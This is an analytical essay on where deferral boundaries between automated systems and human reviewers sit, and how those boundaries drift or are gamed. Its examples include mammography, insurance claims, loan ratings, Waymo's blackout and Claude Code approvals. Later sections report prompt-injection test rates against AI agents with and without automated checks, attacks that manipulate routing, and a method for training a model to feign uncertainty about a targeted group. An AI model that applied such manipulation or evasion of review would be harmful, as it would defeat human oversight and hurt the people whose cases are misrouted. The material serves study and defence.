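The Dutch strategy uses only the AI's uncertainty, but an earlier Google system, CoDoC, also used the radiologists' record. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues described it in 2023 in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*. CoDoC uses past cases to find the AI scores at which clinicians were more reliable than the AI, then defers new cases with those scores to clinicians. This is close to the comparative rule. On stored British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than double reading without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%.

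Large British studies since then have mostly examined simpler arrangements. Google's studies in the National Health Service, published in March 2026, compared two human readers with one human and one AI. Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer* reports that the AI found more invasive cancers, but the human-AI pair more often needed a third expert to settle disagreements, which offset some of the work saved on second readings. A trial with 700,000 women at 30 British sites is now testing AI in place of the second reader (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*). Another British study, GEMINI, used AI to add human review. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* explains that two people read every image as usual, and if they cleared a woman whom the AI would have recalled, a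 panel of senior readers looked again.

### When the mix of images changes

The results for CoDoC, the Dutch strategy and the Norwegian triage all come from simulations on stored images. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* also reports a simulation, which combined AI results with radiologists' historical opinions on 275,900 mammograms. Like the deferral benchmarks, these simulations reuse opinions formed under other conditions. The radiologists were reading a normal mix of images, nearly all of them healthy, and they may read differently once the AI has removed most of the healthy ones.

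In AITIC, standard reading found a cancer in about one woman in 160 and recalled one in 21. Radiologists in the AI strategy read only about 36% of the images, and found a cancer in about one in 50 of those and recalled one in seven. A radiologist who expects cancer that often may look more carefully, and may also treat a faint shadow as suspicious when she would otherwise have ignored it.

AITIC's higher recall rate is consistent with radiologists reading more suspiciously, but the AI's marks could equally have caused it. The results by type of imaging also suggest that the case mix alone doesn't explain the rise. According to Allegretto, detection and recalls rose for ordinary digital mammography but stayed stable for tomosynthesis, which produces a three-dimensional image. The AI removed about two thirds of the reading for both types, so if a richer mix of cancers were enough to make radiologists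 recall more women, recalls for tomosynthesis should have risen too.

Deferring by uncertainty changes the mix in another way. The AI removes obvious cancers along with obviously healthy images, so radiologists would get fewer easy cases of either kind. In the Dutch data, cancer was slightly less common among the deferred examinations (8.6 per 1,000) than among those the AI decided (9.8 per 1,000). But the deferred images were harder, at least for the AI, whose AUC was 0.96 when it was certain and 0.87 when it was uncertain.

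MASAI is better evidence of how radiologists behave because they actually worked from separate lists. If the earlier studies' proportions held, about one examination in 18 on the double-reading list contained a detectable cancer, compared with about one in 1,200 on the single-reading list. Most of the trial's radiologists read at least 5,000 examinations a year. A radiologist who read that many from the single-reading list alone would encounter about four detectable cancers a year, with no second reader to catch any she missed. The trial's good overall results suggest that working from either list did not greatly reduce accuracy, although the AI's help may have hidden some loss.

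Measuring directly how the mix of cases affects radiologists' decisions requires showing the same images in different mixes. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* had four radiologists review images from 220 women, but all four saw the enriched set, so there was no ordinary mix for comparison. A screening programme could put past examinations with known outcomes in both an ordinary list and an AI-filtered list, then randomly assign radiologists to the lists. Any difference in their decisions on those examinations would come from the list.

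## How boundaries drift and how they are gamed

A deferral rule uses past data to compare a model with its reviewers. That comparison can go out of date when the incoming cases change, the organisation replaces or retrains the model, or the reviewers get better or worse. People can also push cases across the boundary on purpose.

A small drop in staff accuracy can make deferral no longer worthwhile. In claim group B from the earlier insurance example, the model is right on 80% of its 150 daily claims and staff on 90%, so deferring them adds 15 right decisions a day. If staff accuracy falls to 78%, deferral instead loses three a day. If a review must add at least 0.05 right decisions per claim to be worthwhile, deferral stops being worthwhile once staff accuracy drops below 85%. The model's confidence scores haven't changed, so a rule based only on them will keep sending these claims to the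 same staff.

A better model can have the same effect. If a new version gets 92% of group B right, deferring those claims to staff who get 90% right makes the results worse. A new model's confidence scores may also be distributed differently, and the old threshold will then defer different claims.

An insurer can tell the three causes apart if it keeps a file of old claims with known answers. Running the current model on the file shows whether the model has changed, and mixing some of the old claims into the reviewers' queue shows whether the reviewers have. If both do as well as before on old claims but worse on new ones, the claims have changed. About 100 test claims will usually reveal a fall from 90% to 78%, because the standard error is only three to four percentage points. That is too few to distinguish 78% from 80%, but an error that small has little effect.

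### Unfamiliar cases

Fraudsters change their methods once a bank starts catching them, which makes the comparison between the model's confidence and staff accuracy less reliable. The model may give high confidence scores on a kind of fraud missing from its training data, and the estimate of how often staff are right also comes from older kinds.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) argue that a system should switch between deferral policies according to how uncertain it is. Pearson's master's thesis of the same title (2024) describes two methods. One lowers the model's stated confidence on cases far from its training data, so that it doesn't keep unfamiliar cases because it is overconfident. The other first checks whether a case resembles past ones, then sends familiar cases through the learned comparison between model and reviewer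 and unfamiliar ones straight to a person.

Suppose a fraud ring starts sending an insurer invoices from invented clinics, with ordinary amounts and dates. The model gives each invoice a 97% chance of being valid, and the learned rule would let the model pay it. The familiarity check could send the invoices to staff if the clinics' details look unlike anything in past claims, but it would miss them if the forgers copied a real clinic's invoices closely enough.

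Pearson and colleagues report that both methods improved calibration and beat the leading alternatives on fraud detection. The thesis used synthetic experts, so it couldn't test the main reason for the policy, that people adapt to new situations better than models do. A wave of new fraud could also produce more unfamiliar cases than staff can handle. Pearson's methods keep each person's workload within set limits, so some of those cases may then have to stay with the model.

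### Reviewers who tire

People's accuracy can change within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a 2020 study in which 197 radiologists read mammograms at workshops. Their specificity, the share of women without cancer whom they correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. This drop alone doesn't prove that they became less accurate overall, since readers who raise more false alarms may also miss fewer cancers. In the Claude Code experiment, testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on.

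Mou and colleagues add time to the comparative rule. If p is the model's chance of being right on a case and q(t) is the reviewer's chance at time t, the system defers when

q(t) ≥ p.

Tracking the time of day helps only if the reviewer is better than the model at some hours and worse at others. If even a tired reviewer beats the model on a kind of case, the system should defer those cases to the reviewer at any hour.

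The researchers built two versions, both trained with an adapted form of the standard loss for learned deferral. The simpler one learns a separate deferral output for each position in a work session, such as the 30th image. The other has a memory and handles each case as follows:

1. A neural network extracts the relevant features of the case.
2. A second network combines them with a running summary of the session and a record of whether the reviewer got the last deferred case right. If the system kept the previous case, the record stays as it was.
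3. As in ordinary learned deferral, the system takes the highest-scoring option, which is either an answer or "defer".

They compared both versions with ordinary learned deferral, which ignores time, on photographs, chest X-rays and tweets that might contain hate speech. The figures are accuracy, except for the X-rays, where they are AUC:

| Task | How the simulated reviewer changes | Ordinary rule | Rule for each position | Rule with memory |
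|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Sharp late decline | 90.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| Photographs | Temporary lapse | 91.5% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
| Photographs | Gradual late decline | 93.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| X-rays | Working week, general | 0.792 | 0.837 | 0.836 |
| X-rays | Working week, emergency department | 0.774 | 0.807 | 0.806 |
| Tweets | Steady decline | 90.7% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| Tweets | Warm-up, then fatigue | 91.1% | 92.4% | 92.5% |
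| Tweets | Improvement with practice | 93.0% | 93.4% | 93.9% |

Both versions won every comparison, but Mou and colleagues had chosen or designed reviewers who drifted a lot. The photograph curves come from three real people, picked from 18 whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. The full dataset had 2,571 people. When the researchers replayed the three people's actual answers, the gains were similar, though the smallest was too uncertain to count as an improvement.

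The X-ray test is more revealing about ordinary fatigue. Its fatigue pattern comes from a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists, whose drafts matched the final reports less closely as each day went on. Mou and colleagues scaled this pattern to the accuracy range of real radiologists and found the drift too small to change who should decide. They then amplified it and call the result a stress test. So the paper shows that a system can follow strong drift, but it gives little reason to think most hospitals need to move their boundary during the day.

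Most of the gain on photographs came from knowing the reviewer's usual pattern. Withholding all feedback about the reviewer's recent answers lowered the memory version's performance by at most 0.36 percentage points. Feedback helped more when the reviewer departed from the pattern, but it still added no more than about 0.6 points in the reported tests of a temporary drop.

An organisation could probably get much of the benefit from a timetable that defers fewer borderline cases late in a shift, or from longer breaks. Feedback on one person is too noisy to show much within a day. For a reviewer who is right 78% of the time, an accuracy estimate from her last 20 decisions has a standard error of about nine percentage points. A timetable based on pooled data also avoids keeping a running score for each employee. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use such scores to monitor individuals.

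A system that defers to reviewers based on their accuracy can also miss a reviewer's recovery, because once it stops deferring to someone who is doing badly, it gets no more results from her. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the system make a small share of its choices at random. The method receives feedback only on whether the action it took was right, and it allows for experts who come and go.

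They proved that, under certain assumptions, the method's average shortfall against the best fixed rule of a simple kind shrinks at least as fast as 1/T^(1/3), where T is the number of cases. Halving the guaranteed shortfall can therefore take eight times as many cases. Because the method's random choices include the answers themselves, an insurer that followed it literally would occasionally pay or refuse a claim at random. Randomising only which claims get a human review would be better, though the proof doesn't cover that version.

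### Skills that fade

A reviewer who rarely practises may lose skill for longer than a tired one. The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting polyps in late 2021. The centres then switched the AI on or off by date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

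The study compared unassisted examinations from about three months before and three months after the AI was introduced. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

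A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the AI from the effects of other changes over the same period. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* lists time trends, the season and changes in the patients as possible explanations for the fall in the detection rate. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

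Workload is harder to rule out. Eligible examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been busier and more tired. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also cautioned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

A newer Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

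| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results after the AI differed significantly from those before it. The confidence intervals also exclude a fall as large as the Polish one, although the two studies counted different things. The less experienced doctors had gained more than a year of extra practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some loss of skill. A few of them also did very few examinations in that phase.

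Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Reviewers of deferred cases are like the Polish doctors, because the automation keeps running. But the doctors in both studies still did every examination themselves. Reviewers no longer see routine cases, which could erode their skills more.

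#### How automation can undermine its own reviewers

If practice on routine cases maintains the skill that difficult ones require, automation can erode that skill and so justify more automation. The insurer's staff used to decide 1,000 claims a day and now decide only the 150 in group B. If their accuracy on those claims slips from 90% to 84%, deferral adds six right decisions a day, fewer than the 7.5 needed to justify it, so under the comparative rule the model should decide group B as well. That is correct given the staff's current accuracy, but it leaves nobody in practice when the model fails. New employees also never learn the work, whereas many of the Allegheny County staff had learned theirs before they had a score.

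The insurer could instead pay staff to judge, say, 50 extra claims a day as practice, while the system's decisions stand. At 0.05 per claim, this costs the equivalent of 2.5 right decisions a day. Deferral with practice then beats fully automating group B as long as staff accuracy stays above about 87%. Old, difficult claims with known answers would probably be better practice than easy new ones, since staff could find out at once whether they were right. The colonoscopy studies don't show how much practice would be enough, or whether the loop occurs under deferral.

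### Staff who re-enter the data

A boundary can drift without bad intent, but some people have a reason to want a case on one side of it. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013) studied 242,011 consumer loan applications at a large European bank and found employees gaming the boundary. Loan officers entered each customer's details, and a formula produced a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). The system automatically rejected anyone whose rating was worse than a cut-off. Officers couldn't override a rejection, but they could change the details and request a new rating. Their bonus depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether customers repaid.

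One officer entered a €4,000 loan application for a customer with debts of €23,000. The rating was 12 and the cut-off was 11, so the system rejected it. The officer raised the customer's recorded monthly income from €1,900 to €1,950 and lowered the recorded debts to €10,000, and the application passed. She then changed the debts to €19,000, and the application failed again. She put them back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

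The bank tightened its cut-off from 14 to 11 in January 2009, which let the researchers see whether officers' behaviour followed it. The table gives the average number of ratings that officers requested per application, by the first rating:

| Period | First rating just passed | First rating just failed |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at 14 | 2.09 | 3.23 |
| Cut-off at 11 | 1.93 | 2.76 |

The jump moved with the cut-off. Manipulation could explain this, but an honest officer also has more reason to check her typing after a rejection. The repayment records are stronger evidence of manipulation. Among loans that only just met the old cut-off, 12.15% of those with more than two ratings defaulted within a year, compared with 7.09% of the others. At the new cut-off, the figures were 10.11% and 7.83%. The difference was significant only at the cut-off, where re-entering data could turn a rejection into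 a loan. Defaults were also more common when officers made their changes quickly.

This bank's system decided which applications could become loans and rejected the rest without sending them to a reviewer. But the same manipulation would work on any deferral boundary that depends on data staff enter. For example, a claims handler with a daily target could change an invoice date so that the system pays a claim instead of sending it for a slow review.

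Finding such changes requires a record of every attempt. The bank's official systems kept only the last one, but the researchers could detect the pattern because a little-used risk management system had stored them all. Manipulation happened even though the bank checked a random sample of the paperwork. The published version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), estimates that the incentives cut the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. It recommends better incentives or robust procedures for catching false data, but the bank's records don't show how well either would work.

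### Users who switch off the requests

Some users can move the boundary openly. In Claude Code, a user can write an "allow-rule" that lets certain commands run without asking for approval. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written one for shell commands, which can control most of a computer. It reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for whole programming languages, such as Python. The language rules are nearly as broad, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. Users also started 25% of interactive sessions in a mode that bypasses permission requests.

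The product offers these settings, so these users aren't cheating. Many have probably decided that the requests aren't worth their time, and the evidence on approval fatigue suggests they have a point. They don't object to review in general, since users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan gives them a real choice about the work, so fewer people might turn off the requests if they were less frequent and more meaningful.

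Approval records don't show the problem, because a command covered by an allow-rule never produces a request. To find it, an organisation has to check the settings files and the mode each session starts in. To counter the problem, Anthropic sets aside the broadest allow-rules in auto mode, so the commands they cover go through the automated check. The rules apply again when the user switches to another mode. Anthropic tested the check against human approval, as described earlier, but it doesn't report how setting the rules aside affected users' behaviour. Some users may respond by leaving auto mode.

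### Institutions that invent uncertainty

A company can misuse its deferral system against the people whose cases it handles. Suppose a lender wants to avoid a certain group of customers, but rejecting them openly could break discrimination law. It could instead make its model seem uncertain about them, then send them into a review so slow and demanding that many give up. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) showed that this is technically easy, although it doesn't report any lender doing it.

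Their method trains the model normally on most people. For the targeted group, it trains the model towards probabilities that are nearly equal but still slightly favour the right answer. With C possible answers, the target for the right one is

ε + (1 − ε) / C,

and each wrong answer gets (1 − ε) / C. If there are two answers and ε is 0.2, the right answer gets 60% and the wrong one 40%. The model still chooses correctly, but a rule that defers everything below 90% will defer the whole group.

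An accuracy audit would miss this manipulation. In a test on loan data, the researchers targeted people under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a home improvement loan. The model's accuracy on that group was 93.6% before the manipulation and 93.7% after.

The manipulation does damage calibration, because the model is right about the targeted group far more often than its stated confidence implies. The proposed audit uses this as follows:

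1. The auditor chooses a set of past cases with known answers.
2. The company commits to one model and runs it on them. It supplies a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. The proof shows that the confidence scores really came from that model, while keeping the model secret.
3. The protocol groups the predictions by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy.
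4. The company fails if any gap exceeds a limit set in advance.

In the loan test, the gap at the targeted confidence level was about 11 percentage points, smaller than the 34-point gap between 60% and 94%. This is probably because the model gave similar scores to other people about whom it was truly uncertain. An auditor who suspects discrimination against a particular group should therefore also check that group separately. The proof took 0.42 seconds per loan case, so 1,000 cases would take about seven minutes. For a large image model, it took about 333 seconds per image, so 1,000 images would take nearly four days.

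Rabanser and colleagues point out that the audit works only if the auditor's cases include enough people from the targeted group. A failure can result from either deliberate manipulation or an unintentional calibration problem, so it should lead to further investigation. A company could pass and still mistreat people whose cases it defers, because the audit covers only the model's confidence. Comparing waiting times and withdrawn applications between groups would help reveal such mistreatment.

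### Outsiders who change the routing

People outside the organisation can design inputs to influence whether the system or a person decides a case. They may want the system to decide a fraudulent case alone because a person would notice the fraud, or they may want to overload the reviewers. Rabanser and colleagues describe earlier research in which attackers corrupted training data so that many inputs went to human reviewers, which raises costs and delays everyone else's cases.

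An attack that floods human reviewers with deferrals should be visible as a sudden cluster of similar cases. An attack that prevents deferral is harder to see, because when it succeeds the result looks like an ordinary confident decision. Random human checks of automatic decisions are the obvious way to find such attacks, though a small sample may miss a rare one. *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, 2026) presents a general framework for attacking and defending deferral systems.

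AI agents face a related threat from instructions hidden in web pages or files. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 such scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate was only 0.09% when the latest Claude models ran without auto mode's check, so the test provides little evidence of how much the check helped them. The difference was clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's own automatic review. OpenAI has since updated that review, and the attackers had developed their methods against an older Claude model, so none of these rates shows what an attacker who targeted the current system could achieve.

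## What exception rates show about a misplaced boundary

When a boundary has drifted, or people have learned to game it, managers often first notice that more cases are leaving the automated path. This exception rate is easy to count, but a rise can have very different causes, so it doesn't by itself show that the boundary is in the wrong place. A breakdown by kind of case is usually more informative than the total.

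Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims a day. At first 90% are routine, and the system defers 5% of those. The other 10% are unusual, such as claims for treatment abroad, and the system defers 40% of them. The table shows two ways in which the total could rise to about 12%:

| | Routine claims deferred | Unusual claims deferred | Deferral rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 45 of 900 (5%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 8.5% |
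| More unusual claims arrive | 40 of 800 (5%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 12.0% |
| System defers more routine claims | 81 of 900 (9%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 12.1% |

If more unusual claims are arriving, the system is still treating each kind of claim as it did before. The insurer should find out where the new claims come from. Perhaps it has started selling policies to people who travel. It should also check whether it has enough staff for 120 reviews a day. If the change lasts, the insurer will soon have enough of these claims to train the model on them.

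If the system starts deferring more of the routine claims, the model, the threshold or the data has changed, so hiring more staff is the wrong first response. For example, a new model version may be less confident, or a large chain of clinics may have changed its invoice layout.

The overall deferral rate can also stay the same while the mix of deferred claims changes. If unusual claims fall to 5% of all claims while the system starts deferring 6.8% of routine ones, the overall rate is still about 8.5%.

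This breakdown works only if the insurer sorts claims by facts that don't come from the model, such as the country of treatment. If it sorted them by the model's confidence, a drop in that confidence would look as though customers were sending harder claims.

Alerts can rise without any obvious change in the cases. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* followed models that predict kidney injury, delirium and sepsis. At one hospital, alerts and false alarms rose over the years, although the conditions were no more common and the models ranked patients about as well as before. This was probably because staff were recording more observations for each patient. Alerts at a second hospital stayed stable.

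### Whether reviewers change the outcome

The breakdown shows where the extra reviews come from, but not whether they do any good. The missing measure is how often reviewers change the outcome and are right. In the last row of the table, staff review 36 more routine claims a day than they used to. Here are three things that might happen to those 36:

| | Answers changed | Changed rightly | Changed wrongly | Net gain |
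|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff nearly always agree with the system | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Staff correct the system | 12 | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| Staff disagree but are no more accurate | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Using the earlier figure, a review is worthwhile if it adds at least 0.05 right decisions, so 36 reviews have to add at least 1.8. Only the second case meets that threshold. The model in that case has probably got worse, and deferral is protecting customers while someone repairs it. In the first case, the system has become too cautious and could decide these claims alone. In the third, staff need better information, and the reviews are a waste of time until they have it.

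To collect these figures, the insurer has to record the answer the system would have given on each claim it deferred. Someone other than the reviewer then has to establish the right answer for at least a sample of claims. Without that second step, the last two cases look identical, because staff change 12 answers in both.

### How US bank regulators read overrides

Bank regulators have interpreted a high override rate in two opposite ways. In a bulletin on credit scores, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 1997) treated it as a problem with the staff, listing "excessive overrides" among the ways banks were misusing their scoring models.

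In guidance developed with the Federal Reserve, OCC (2011) treated overrides mainly as evidence about the model. It told banks to examine the reasons for overrides and track their outcomes. A high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved the model's performance, often meant that the model needed revision or redevelopment.

The second of those conditions is much better evidence than the first. If staff keep improving on a model, they know something it lacks, which the bank can try to add. A high rate alone could mean a bad model or bad overrides. The bail judges described earlier overrode 18% of recommendations, and about 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. A city that looked only at the rate might have rebuilt the algorithm, even though the judges' overrides were the bigger problem.

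The advice on overrides is no longer in force. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the 2011 guidance, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the 1997 bulletin. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, has no passage on overrides. It keeps the more general advice to compare a model's outputs with actual outcomes, listen to its users, and consider adjusting or rebuilding a model that no longer performs as expected.

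The new guidance is also weaker because regulators won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, and because it excludes generative AI and AI agents. The OCC says the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use these systems. Banks can still track overrides and have good reason to keep doing so.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a remote employee a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) stresses that the car can reject the employee's suggestion, so this isn't strictly deferral. But a car that won't move until somebody answers depends on its reviewer as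 much as a deferred claim does.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the outage caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the backlog left some cars stopped in already congested streets.

According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave the state regulator, signals began to fail at around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for some hours. Requests rose well above their usual volume at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of those stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the other cars.

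These stops are an imperfect measure of the backlog. Some were due to ordinary congestion, and Waymo notes that without expert review it can't always tell whether a stopped car needed help. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which seems to confuse the number of stops with the number of cars.

#### Effects on emergency services

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that the city logged 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, stationary Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late.

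A stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. At the substation fire, firefighters had to move a Waymo car to make room for more crews. Another car blocked a unit on its way to a fire near Grant Avenue, and a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo 21 minutes after the city had first told the company to keep its cars away. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's emergency hotline that afternoon and evening and spent two hours and 36 minutes on them, most of it on hold.

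SFMTA warns that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. Emergency calls were about 40% above average, and most had nothing to do with driverless cars. The incident count is probably too low because staff put emergency work ahead of keeping records. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended service, so the suspension did not clear the streets quickly.

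#### Why the old boundary failed

Waymo said it had set up the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment and was now refining them to match its current scale. The autonomous-vehicle safety expert Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the incident was an "operational management failure", because Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once. He said the cars' software did not seem to have failed and that Waymo should have suspended service sooner.

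This looks like the change in the mix of cases described in the earlier table. Dark signals are normally rare, so asking about some of them takes little staff time. During the blackout they were widespread, and a rule that had worked in smaller outages produced far more requests than staff could answer. An insurer that receives more unusual claims can hire people over the following months, but Waymo had minutes, so it needed a rule that made cars request less help when many needed it at once.

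Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden surges in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of requests. That change is sensible if staff were mostly confirming what the cars would have done anyway. The 7,000 crossings are consistent with this, but Waymo's accounts don't state how many involved a request or how often staff told a car not to go.

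*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that seven driverless-vehicle companies, including Waymo, all refused to disclose how often remote staff step in, so outsiders can't calculate the exception rate. The report also cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

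### How a small rise can overwhelm reviewers

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That can be enough as long as the cars need help at different times. The simplest standard model of a queue shows how quickly it can stop being enough. It assumes that requests arrive at random and that one team handles them one at a time, with varying handling times. If staff can clear μ requests an hour and λ arrive, then

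average time to resolution = 1 / (μ − λ) hours.

Suppose that staff can clear 20 an hour, so that each request takes three minutes of work on average:

| Requests per hour | Average time to resolution |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6 minutes |
| 16 | 15 minutes |
| 18 | 30 minutes |
| 19 | 1 hour |
| 20 or more | Grows without limit |

An increase of about a fifth, from 16 requests an hour to 19, makes the average time four times as long. The spare time staff have at 16 an hour keeps waits short, even if it makes them look slightly underused. Above 20, the queue grows for as long as the surge lasts. At 30 requests an hour, the backlog grows by ten every hour, so after three hours a new request joins about 30 others and waits an hour and a half.

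The same arithmetic applies to a deferral rate. A system that handles 188 cases an hour and defers 8.5% of them sends staff 16 requests an hour. At 12%, it sends between 22 and 23. Either of the rises in the insurance example would therefore overwhelm a team that could clear 20 an hour, even if the boundary were right for every claim.

These are not Waymo's figures, and a blackout is harder to manage than in the model because requests come in clusters and a waiting car can block others. Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have to free certain cars first. He speculates that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests could have caused longer delays than the staff shortage alone would have. The harm from a delay depends on what a case does while it waits. An insurance claim can sit in a queue for an hour without much harm, whereas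 a car stopped in the middle of a junction blocks traffic.

### Sepsis alerts during the pandemic

Hospitals had a similar surge in sepsis alerts in early 2020. Many American hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores patients' risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score is high. These alerts take up staff time as deferrals do, though they aren't deferrals themselves.

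Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case:

| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | −35% |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | +43% |
| Patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. That explains some of the rise in the share, but not the rise in the number of alerts. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts a day would have been only 14% of the smaller patient total. The rest of the increase came from 410 additional alerts a day, so the hospitals must have had more patients whom the model rated high-risk.

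The study didn't measure accuracy, so the new alerts may have been right. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 anyway, after nurses complained that there were too many. Wong and colleagues point out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short of time. They add that hospitals had designed many of their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections, so those procedures may not suit patients with COVID-19.

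Epic has since released a better model, but alert volume is still a problem. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within 12 hours. The score needed to catch that 60% ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100 across the health systems. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore get far too many alerts or miss far too many patients.

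Muting further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first is an obvious way to reduce the number of alerts. The four-system study recommends this, while noting that it can't make the alerts more accurate. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found that muting could make alerts less accurate. When they judged each prediction separately, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one, and the AUC was 0.62. Muting alerts for eight hours lowered the AUC to 0.53, barely better than guessing. The exception rate falls but the system gets worse, because an early false alarm can silence the alerts that would have come shortly before the patient developed sepsis.

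### When hardly anyone objects

A low exception rate can be just as misleading. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but approve 97% of individual permission requests. Anthropic accepts that most of the approved commands are probably safe, but suspects that many users approve them without reading them. The 39% doesn't measure how many plans are unsafe either, since many of those rejections must be about preferences rather than danger.

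A 3% rejection rate could mean that three of every 100 commands were dangerous and users caught all of them. It could also mean that ten were dangerous, and users caught one, let nine run, and rejected two harmless commands by mistake. The second case is plausible, since paid testers in Anthropic's experiment caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

Anthropic reports that at Gusto, a payroll company, auto mode's automated check blocks at least one command in about 10% of sessions. Anthropic calls this evidence that the check is useful and doesn't slow legitimate work, but the figure shows only that the check is active, not whether the blocked commands were dangerous.

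Looking for harm directly is better than counting objections, and Anthropic tried this in the comparison of flagged sessions mentioned earlier. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 out of 10 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a company's live database. The reported rates of unrequested harm at least that severe were 6.3% under manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode.

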